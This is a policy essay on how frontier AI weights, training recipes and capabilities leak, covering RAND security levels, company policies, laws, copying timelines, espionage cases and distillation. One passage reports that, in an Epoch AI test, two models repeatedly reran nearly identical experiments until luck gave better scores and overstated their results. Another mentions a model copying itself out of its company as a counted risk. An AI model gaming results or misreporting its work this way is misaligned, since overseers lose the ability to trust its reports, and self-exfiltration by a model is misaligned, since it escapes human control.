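If AI really is doubling the rate of progress, it must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple formula in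 which labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the rate takes nine times as much research labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to roughly ten because easy improvements run out. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and Cotra had not seen the redacted evidence.

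Epoch AI's results suggest the opposite. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to do a whole research project alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of accelerator time and no internet access. They had to invent a training method that improved on a strong baseline by as much as SDPO, a recent human invention that neither had seen. Sol's method, which apparently copied older techniques, achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain once its slower training was taken into account. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until luck produced a better score, and their reports overstated the results.

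Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still couldn't match it. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but dropped it after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea is still a bottleneck, as is having one. A written recipe was not enough for these models, just as it wasn't enough for Collins's physicists.

METR and Epoch AI can both be right because they measured different things. Anthropic's models work alongside some of the world's best AI researchers, who choose the problems, notice suspicious results and have a huge amount of computing power. Epoch AI tested models without such researchers. Its test used only one human invention, and newer models existed by the time the results came out, so 15 per cent is a poor guide to what a model stolen in December 2026 could do. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable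 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that even the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index did not meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

A model can look more independent than it is. OpenAI said that a short prompt was enough for GPT-5.6 Sol to post-train a smaller model called Luna, which means carrying out the later stages of its training. Sol chose the settings, selected the chips and ran the training script, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. But Sol was working inside a company that already had a script, and a thief with only Sol's weights would have to write one.

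For now, a stolen model would probably speed up a capable AI laboratory considerably but help a group without its own AI researchers much less. Stolen documents similarly helped East Germany's strongest industries the most.

Even a capable laboratory would need computing power to develop new models with the stolen one. Suppose the thief's researchers are as good as Anthropic's, the stolen model makes them ten times as productive, and they have a tenth of Anthropic's computing power for experiments. In Cotra's formula, the higher productivity and the smaller computing power cancel out, so the thief would improve its methods only as fast as Anthropic did before AI began to help. Anthropic, with the same model and all its computing power, would improve its methods about three times as fast as the thief.

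## How well are frontier weights guarded today?

The leading AI companies can probably keep their weights away from most criminals, but not from a capable government that badly wants them. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five security levels. Only the fourth and fifth are meant to stop state hackers. The law does little to raise security because it mostly lets companies choose their own security goals.

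### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights defined five security levels (SL) by the kind of attacker a developer's defences would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Roughly what that attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
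| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The same intelligence service could be an SL4 or an SL5 attacker, depending on how much it wants the weights. A company at SL4 might therefore be safe from a government for years, then lose its weights once that government made them a priority.

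RAND relied heavily on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. Its security levels are therefore expert judgements, like the Defense Science Board's guess that secrets last five years. RAND gives no leak rate for each level, and there is no public count of attempted thefts from which to calculate one.

RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard than ideas. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a company has a reasonable chance of noticing or blocking a copy, whereas an engineer can carry the architecture out in her head. (RAND has a separate scale for algorithmic insights.)

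### What changes at level 4?

Up to about SL3, a company mostly needs stricter versions of the security measures careful companies already use. RAND's urgent recommendations in 2024 included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, watching for disloyal insiders and paying outsiders to test the defences. RAND thought companies could do most of this within about a year.

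Stopping the most capable attackers requires different hardware and different working habits. RAND's examples were physical limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, special hardware that runs a model without releasing its weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research. In 2024, RAND thought these might take five years to develop and install, until about 2029. It also thought it was impossible at the time to protect a model connected to the internet from these attackers.

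The limit on outgoing data is the easiest of these to understand, because it turns the size of the file into a defence:

time to copy the file = file size in bits ÷ connection speed

Copying Kimi K3's weights takes a few hours at one gigabit per second but 144 days at one megabit per second, by which time newer models would probably have clearly overtaken the stolen one. The slower connection could still carry about 20,000 words of English a second, so physically limiting a connection to that speed would make it little use for copying weights while still letting the model answer many questions. But the limit would also slow down the laboratory's own engineers, who need to move weights around.

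### The December 2026 assessments

Two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined security at both companies, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's report, which was published on 4 December.

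Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt a precise rating, because an outsider can't easily check how many employees can reach the weights or how quickly anyone would notice a large transfer. The true level could be somewhat higher or lower. But the objection doesn't affect the main conclusion, because Anthropic itself doesn't claim in its August 2026 risk report that its protections can stop a sophisticated state attack.

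Even a small team can get into some of these companies' systems. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, says they did so as part of a bug-hunting programme. The break-in is weaker evidence about weights than it sounds, since weights should have much stronger protection than most of a company's systems.

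The weights are also becoming more attractive to governments. Two days before the *Financial Times* report, the US National Security Agency warned that recent discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects sensitive data. A government that stole a model capable of such discoveries might be able to repeat them.

### What the companies promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy it examined committed the developer to protecting the weights of more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves. The policies also set conditions for halting development if the protections aren't good enough. They differ much more on which thieves the company expects to stop.

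Anthropic is the most specific about this. Its current standard, ASL-3, is its own label, distinct from RAND's SL3, and also covers safeguards against misuse. In 2025, when Anthropic introduced the standard, it described the security part as protection "against non-state threat actors". An earlier version of its policy, quoted in the essay *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, said the standard should stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded sophisticated insiders and employees working for a foreign state.

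The August 2026 risk report kept roughly the same limits. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it excluded sophisticated insiders and states with new methods of attack from the scope of its protections, and said that no frontier developer could reliably stop them. The protection Anthropic says it has is therefore close to the protection it aims for. But that target has hardly changed since Anthropic introduced it for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, while its models have become far more capable. By August 2026 it had an internal-only model somewhat better than Mythos 5, its most capable model available to outsiders. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) thought the theft of this internal model would be extremely bad, and called the exclusion of states "No good".

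People disagree about whether Anthropic meets even its own target. The essay on its policy argues that weights can be only as secure as the cloud companies that host them, and that Anthropic probably couldn't stop a corporate spy at one of those companies. An Anthropic employee replied that, in their impression, the company was highly protected against everyone on its list, including staff at partner companies with physical access to the machines. The August report can't settle the dispute, because although it lists ten protections, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, Anthropic redacted the caveats on six of them. Anthropic has a good reason to hide weaknesses from thieves, but the redactions also keep the public from seeing them.

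Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder. New computing capacity comes from many providers, some with weaker security than others, and attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. Stricter customer checks and defences against distillation also make theft relatively more attractive, because they block easier ways to obtain a model's abilities. Besides theft, the risk report also counts a model copying itself out of the company as a risk.

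OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires stronger security for any model that OpenAI rates "High" for dangerous capabilities. The company has treated its leading models as High in biology since July 2025 and said that it had the required safeguards in place. But the framework mainly describes kinds of protection, such as access controls and outside audits, and does not tie them to RAND's levels, so OpenAI can meet its own standard and still be below SL3.

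Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. The framework does not state which level Google has reached. Under these recommendations, Anthropic should already be at SL3 if METR is right that AI has helped double the company's rate of progress. It would need SL4 before its models could fully automate AI research.

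### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and for the physical infrastructure they depend on. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies a year later. Most companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has refused to sign.

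Under the code, a company has to define a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. A stricter draft from March 2025 set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final version covers many of the same attackers but gives regulators no fixed level to measure a company against.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, depends even more on companies' own promises. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it secures unreleased weights, and then follow it. A developer that promises only modest security therefore complies by delivering it. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size.

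SB 53 also makes developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model and nobody had yet been harmed, the company would not have to report the theft under this rule. The law will therefore not produce the count of thefts needed to estimate λ. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline.

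### The export rule of January 2025

The United States briefly planned to control weights much as Britain controlled textile machines. The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in its last week, in January 2025, and it contained the first American export controls on weights. A company would need a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

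The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because restricting their export achieves little when anyone can download a better one. Each time a developer such as Meta or Moonshot raised that threshold by releasing a stronger open-weight model, the rule would therefore have covered fewer closed models.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, told officials not to enforce it, and promised a replacement. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 took a more cooperative approach to preventing theft, asking government agencies to work with developers against hackers and disloyal insiders.

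Losing the rule probably made little difference to the risk of theft. Unlike Britain's machine makers, who wanted to sell abroad, a company with a closed model already wants to keep its weights to itself, and thieves would ignore a licensing requirement. The rule's security conditions for some overseas data centres were more useful, because they would also have protected weights that a company chose to store there.

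### Could the companies do much more?

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to". Rosen agrees that they need better defences. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports her view that companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see, which could slow the development of new models. Rosen also wants the government to help by sharing classified threat assessments and its own specialists.

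A simple calculation shows how much of a slowdown a company might accept out of self-interest. Suppose theft would cost it its whole lead over a rival. Then it breaks even when

fraction of research speed lost = fall in yearly chance of theft × lead in months ÷ 12

With a six-month lead, and security that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 40 per cent to 10 per cent, this gives 0.3 × 6 ÷ 12 = 0.15, so the company should accept research that is up to 15 per cent slower. The real figure would be lower, because stealing the weights doesn't give the thief the training recipe and so wouldn't erase the whole lead.

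But the calculation includes only the company's own loss. If a thief used the model for cyberattacks or to develop weapons, other people would bear most of the harm, so a company acting in its own interest would spend too little on security. That is the best argument for Neuberger's view that the law should require more security. Such a law would also prevent any American laboratory from falling behind another by being careful, although foreign rivals could still gain.

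The Defense Science Board's advice to keep fewer secrets and guard them better suits weights more than it suits most secrets. RAND pointed out that most people who use weights don't need read access to the whole file, so a company could let researchers run experiments through an interface that makes copying difficult. This would hinder some work, but much less than cutting every researcher off from the weights.

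Waiting could make better security more expensive. According to a 2025 study described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, even the most advanced data centres then under construction were probably open to model theft. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the study, said companies could end up with dozens of sites that they can't upgrade to the security they need.

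In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on safety and security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It is unclear how much of that work is meant to protect weights from theft and how much to stop customers from misusing the model.

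## How fast do training recipes and laboratory skills spread?

Skilled laboratories with enough computing power have matched or nearly matched major AI methods within about four to seven months of learning that the methods worked. Groups that lacked hardware or started late took closer to two years or never succeeded. A laboratory can keep its weights on a few guarded machines, but its training recipe also exists in code, documents and the memories of employees, who can change jobs. At the frontier, the cost of computing power probably protects a lead better than secrecy about methods does.

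### What makes a recipe hard to guard?

In July 2026 RAND followed its report on weights with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, including most of a training recipe but not the data itself. The report drew on consultations with 20 experts in AI research and security. It lists 44 ways for an attacker to obtain an insight, six of them new since RAND's work on weights. As with weights, there is no count of actual thefts.

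Four properties determine how hard an insight is to guard, and two more affect how much it is worth to a thief.

| Property | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Size | A trick that fits in a sentence can leak in conversation, while a system with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to carry |
| Access | Everyone who needs the insight for their job could leak it |
| Medium | Code, documents and memories need different kinds of protection |
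| Observability | Customers can see that a model reasons before it answers, but not how its developer cleaned the data |
| Transferability | A method that also works on other models and chips is worth more to a thief |
| Shelf life | An insight loses its value once someone finds a better method or rivals discover it for themselves |

Even the most valuable insights can be short to describe. The experts thought the central idea of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, could have leaked through a chat at a party. A limit on outgoing data that would delay a terabyte file for months would let a description of that idea through immediately.

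RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, splitting up knowledge so that few people have all of it. Böttger did the same with the porcelain recipe at Meissen. But AI researchers often need to combine what different teams know. In one of RAND's invented examples, a researcher who chooses training data has to find out how a secret recipe depends on that data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, but strict compartments might prevent her from ever getting a useful answer.

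### GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and o1

The time from a public announcement to a copy is easier to measure than the time a secret takes to leak. The table gives four examples.

| Original | Copier | What the copier knew | What the copier lacked | Time from announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | DeepMind's Gopher | The published design and main training settings | OpenAI's code and data | About 7 months |
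| GPT-3 | Meta's OPT-175B | The same, plus later research | OpenAI's code and data | About 23 months |
| AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold, by academics | An outline of the design | The exact design and training methods | About 7 months, with lower accuracy |
| o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | The general approach, and that it worked | The training details and o1's full reasoning | About 4 months |

OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a larger model, that December but didn't announce it for another year. Anyone relying on public announcements would therefore have thought copying GPT-3 took more than twice as long as it did.

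In 2020 EleutherAI, a volunteer group, set out to replicate GPT-3. Its members could read the same GPT-3 paper as DeepMind, but they depended on donated computing power. In February 2022 they released a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

Meta's OPT-175B was roughly as good as GPT-3, but Meta didn't start the main training run until late 2021. Like France's atomic bomb, the model came late mostly because the work began late. Meta's published logbook shows how much skill the run still needed. Over about two months, the engineers had to restart training by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures. When training became unstable, they had to judge how far to lower the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper included little about such problems.

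AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, won an international contest in late 2020. DeepMind initially gave only an outline of how it worked. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the academics who built RoseTTAFold knew AlphaFold 2's main components but not its exact architecture or training methods. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and took roughly half as much computing power to train.

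The University of Washington laboratory that led the work on RoseTTAFold was already expert in the field, having studied protein structure for decades and come second in the same contest. DeepMind published its full method on the day RoseTTAFold's paper appeared. Even with the method public, OpenFold, another academic project, took until 2022 to retrain AlphaFold 2 from scratch and match its accuracy.

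In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and that o1 did better when it had longer to think. OpenAI kept the training details secret and hid o1's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, previewed its own reasoning model in November and released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took perhaps a tenth of the computing power used to train o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

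R1 came close to o1 on many mathematics and programming tests, but by then OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3. The four months also leave out the time when only OpenAI had the method. The press reported on an earlier reasoning project at the company in November 2023, so the copy may have taken 14 months or more, counting from OpenAI's first use of the method.

A laboratory can also copy a method well before it releases anything. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's reasoning method about two weeks after OpenAI announced the model. Anthropic released its first public reasoning model five months after the announcement, so even if the rumour is true, outsiders couldn't have known about it at the time.

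### How much does technique matter at the frontier?

A training recipe is more valuable if leading models are better because of secret methods than if they are better mainly because their developers used more computing power. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these two explanations by comparing the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test with questions from many academic subjects.

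They split each score into four parts:

log-odds of score = 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + release period + developer + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers. The "release period" part captures techniques that spread through the whole field. The "developer" part captures whatever lets one company consistently get more from the same computing power. The remainder, apart from a constant, is specific to each model.

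The equation can convert any technical advantage into an equivalent amount of computing power:

compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ 0.79)

Models from the last period had log-odds 0.69 higher than similar models from the first. A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much computing power as one in late 2024 to get the same score.

At the frontier, training compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance. The best model at the start of the period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best at the end was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much computing power. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between them. More computing power alone would have added 2.9, shared techniques 0.7, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta only 0.3. GPT-4.5 also turned out to be inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, which took away 1.3. (The parts don't quite add up because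 of rounding.)

Technique mattered much more for smaller models. Major developers cut the computing power needed to reach a modest score by a factor of 50, and proprietary and shared techniques contributed about equally to that drop. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as small, little-known ones.

The frontier result is probably right about the period it covers, but Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they had no data on the computing power those models use while answering. Reasoning was the biggest change in technique of the period, and adding ten such models made the frontier depend less on scale, although scale still mattered most. The study also provides little evidence about the companies that would most interest a thief. Mertens and colleagues estimate that OpenAI is about ten times as efficient as small developers, but the estimate is so uncertain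 that OpenAI might have no advantage. The same is true of Anthropic.

The study also can't fully separate computing power from skill, because using 5,000 times as much computing power takes skill. A company that couldn't keep a huge training run stable would have no huge model in the data. Part of the effect that the equation attributes to hardware may therefore come from the kind of knowledge in Meta's logbook.

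### What is a stolen recipe worth?

A training recipe multiplies the effect of the computing power its user already has. In the equation from Mertens and colleagues, a model that scores 50 per cent would score 59 per cent with a recipe that made the same computing power go three times as far, and 69 per cent with ten times the computing power.

Threefold is roughly what a year of progress used to be worth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. A thief with less computing power than the leader could make up the difference only if the stolen recipe was far enough ahead of the methods the thief already had:

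months ahead needed = 8 × log₂(leader's computing power ÷ thief's)

This gives 27 months for a tenfold gap, or about 13 months if methods now improve twice as fast. But few secret methods are likely to have a tenfold lead over what rivals know.

A tenfold gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's essay argues that copying methods would not close such a gap. A new training run takes perhaps three months even if the copier knows exactly what to do, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Leaders can also copy from followers, especially those that publish their methods and weights.

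A rival with plenty of computing power would gain much more from a stolen training recipe. A good method can improve every model its new owner trains until something better replaces it, whereas a stolen model falls clearly behind within months. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. A laboratory that had stolen this technique before its publication could have made each of its own later models more useful, even though the theft would not have given it a model to run. A thief without hardware could also sell a recipe to someone with the hardware to use it.

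Stolen recipes are therefore most dangerous to a leading company when they reach another large laboratory, or a government willing to pay for data centres. Technique matters more to a small group that wants a fairly capable model cheaply than it does at the frontier, but such a group can often use an open-weight model instead of training its own.

### Researchers who change jobs

Anthropic is probably the clearest case of skill spreading without a transfer of model weights. Several people who had led the work on GPT-3 left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded the company in 2021. By December 2021 it was publishing research on its own 52-billion-parameter model. The founders knew how to train a large model and could raise the money to do it, so they didn't need OpenAI's weights.

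Know-how moves towards the biggest companies as well as away from them. Epoch AI points out that researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, and from universities to laboratories with more computing power. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for China's lower cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay there.

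California law makes these moves easy. Since 1872 the state has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to work for a rival after they leave. An employer can stop a researcher from taking files or revealing secrets, but usually can't stop her from joining a competitor. California's courts also won't block a move on the argument that the new job would inevitably lead someone to use an old employer's secrets.

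English law is stricter on employees. In 2025 the press reported that Google DeepMind had bound some staff in London to non-compete clauses of up to a year. A year is longer than it took to copy AlphaFold 2 or o1, so such a clause could protect a new method for most of its useful life.

Suppose 200 people at a Californian laboratory understand an important method, a tenth of them leave each year, and half of those join rivals. Then

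people carrying the method to rivals = 200 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10 a year

If all the former employees used what they knew, the first would arrive at a rival after about five weeks on average. If only one in ten did, the average wait would be a year, the same as Mansfield found for the details of new industrial products. The inputs are invented, but the calculation shows why the behaviour of former employees can matter more than the number of people who know a secret.

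### What have the courts done?

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, is the best-known person convicted of stealing AI secrets. From May 2022 to April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described the chips, hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains its models. During that time he negotiated to join one Chinese start-up and founded another.

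Ding's pitch to investors relied on his skill as well as Google's documents. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that he said he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's system. There is no public sign that his company ever built such a system. Doing so would have required thousands of advanced chips, which are much harder to obtain than 2,000 pages of documents.

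A jury found a former Google engineer guilty in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved he intended or knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

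Ding faced up to ten years in prison on each remaining count. He was sentenced to one day less than a year, fined $2,500 and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The prison term is about as long as the one Parliament set in 1749 for recruiting a skilled worker to go abroad. In October the US government sanctioned his company and a Chinese start-up investor with three related entities. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

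The case moved much more slowly than AI advances. Almost two years passed between Ding's first uploads and his arrest in March 2024, and another two and a half before he was sentenced. The threat of prison may deter other employees, but a conviction can't stop a rival from using a method that has been widely copied by then.

Civil courts can act faster. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. Within days a judge temporarily barred the engineer from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor, as a non-compete clause would have.

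xAI had less success against OpenAI itself. In September 2025 it accused OpenAI of hiring its staff to get its secrets. A judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026, although she allowed xAI to file a new version. xAI hadn't alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged anyone to steal secrets or that the new employees used them at OpenAI. This is hard to show when the knowledge arrives in someone's head, because there may be no file to find.

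### Travel bans and living on site

RAND's new report defines five security levels for insights, matched to the same kinds of attacker as its levels for weights. The first two mostly require ordinary good practice. At level 4, researchers would need approval for foreign travel and would have to disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure. Guards could search them as they left secure areas. Researchers would also have to take holidays so that a stand-in could notice anything suspicious.

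Level 5 would restrict much of a researcher's life. Staff could discuss protected insights only in approved places and could not work on them from home. They would need a government security clearance or something similar, and might have to live on site. Some could not travel to certain countries. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what such protection would require but do not recommend that any laboratory adopt it.

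The experts mostly agreed that strong security would be very expensive and that weaker measures wouldn't stop a determined state. They disagreed about whether any particular insight was valuable enough to justify the disruption.

Britain's artisan laws interfered much less with daily life, because they applied only when a worker agreed to go abroad. RAND's level 5 is closer to Augustus the Strong's treatment of Böttger, except that an AI researcher can resign. Its main weakness is that researchers who resign take everything they remember with them. A clearance requirement would also exclude many foreign researchers, and American laboratories owe part of their lead to attracting them.

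China's recent measures resemble the artisan laws more closely. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government has limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since early 2026. By September, the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission to go abroad, even for short trips. Officials had become more worried about losing talent after Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, for $2 billion, a deal China blocked in April.

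Separate Chinese border rules took effect on 15 September 2026. They let the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). China's internet regulator said the rules would not affect ordinary travellers.

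DeepSeek publishes many of its methods and weights, but officials still restrict its staff. They may think that its engineers know important things that aren't in the papers. They may also simply want the engineers to keep working in China, which would make sense even if DeepSeek had no secrets.

It is too early to measure the effect, but the British experience suggests that some specialists who leave are likely to stay away. Fear of punishment kept some British artisans in France who might otherwise have come home. Bloomberg similarly warned that ambitious Chinese specialists may have to decide early in their careers whether to leave. Those who leave then have a good reason not to return.

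### Is undocumented skill the real barrier?

If undocumented skill keeps rivals behind, a laboratory should worry more about losing its engineers than its documents. The experiments that followers still have to run are good evidence that such skill matters. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, although they can read a large research literature and study other companies' models. If published methods were enough, they could avoid most of that computing. But some of the experiments are presumably attempts to find new methods, so the total doesn't show how much computing copying alone requires.

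Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, models at the 90th percentile used their computing power 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. This could mean that good training depends on judgement that even experienced teams apply unevenly. It could also mean that some models were built for purposes that MMLU-Pro doesn't test.

The opposite view is that most advances are simple once someone has shown that they work. Reasoning models are strong evidence for this. DeepSeek got good results by rewarding correct final answers, and had less success with two more elaborate approaches. Within days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model that played a number game, using about $30 of computing time and without needing a visit from anyone at DeepSeek.

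But the Berkeley researchers already knew how to train language models, and so did nearly everyone else who copied a method quickly. DeepSeek had published its own reinforcement-learning technique months before OpenAI announced o1. RoseTTAFold came from one of the best protein laboratories. These teams can work from a short description because they already have most of the skills it leaves out, as Tupolev's engineers did when they copied the B-29.

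The need for undocumented skill is therefore a serious barrier for newcomers but a fairly weak one for established laboratories. A newcomer with a stolen recipe might need a year or two to hire a team and learn from failed training runs, while an established rival might need only months. These are rough guesses, because there is no AI study equivalent to Giorcelli and Li's comparison of steel plants with and without Soviet training.

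The barrier for newcomers may also be getting lower. Meta's logbook made part of its engineers' experience available for anyone to read. AI agents that run experiments can record every failed attempt and change of settings. Those records would help a laboratory's own staff learn faster, but a thief could copy them along with the weights.

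## How much capability escapes through a model's answers?

A rival that trains on a leading model's answers, a method called distillation, can probably cut the computing power it needs several-fold, but not tenfold. American security agencies say six Chinese companies have done this to American models on an industrial scale. In 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly three to ten months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Nobody knows how much of the open-weight models' progress came from distillation.

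### Why guarding the weights doesn't help

Security around the weights can't stop distillation, because the developer sends the answers out on purpose. Even the one-megabit limit that would stretch a theft of Kimi K3's weights to 144 days would do little. Epoch AI puts the amount of text needed to distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at only about 4 billion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that comes to

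4 billion tokens × 4 bytes = 16 gigabytes

The same slow connection could carry this in a day and a half.

To distil a model, a company writes a large number of questions and tasks, sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and keeps the good answers. It then trains its own model (the student) to reproduce them one token at a time. For each answer, training tries to reduce

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + …)

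where p₁ is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. In the original form of distillation, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Customers usually can't see those, so rivals make do with the text.

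Distillation is also an ordinary way to make a cheap model. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that Google distils its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. She said academics routinely distil commercial models, and that most people consider this legitimate.

A manufacturer that buys a competitor's product and takes it apart is doing something similar, but it can measure every component, whereas a model's customer never sees the weights or the training recipe. But the manufacturer still has to work out how to make the components, while a distiller can train directly on the answers without understanding how the teacher model works.

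Distillation can also start much sooner. Mansfield found that the details of a new industrial product took about a year to reach rivals. When Anthropic released a new model during one distillation campaign, the company responsible moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

This kind of distillation counts as a leak, even if the rival paid for every answer, because unlike taking apart a purchased product, it breaks the American companies' terms of use. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China.

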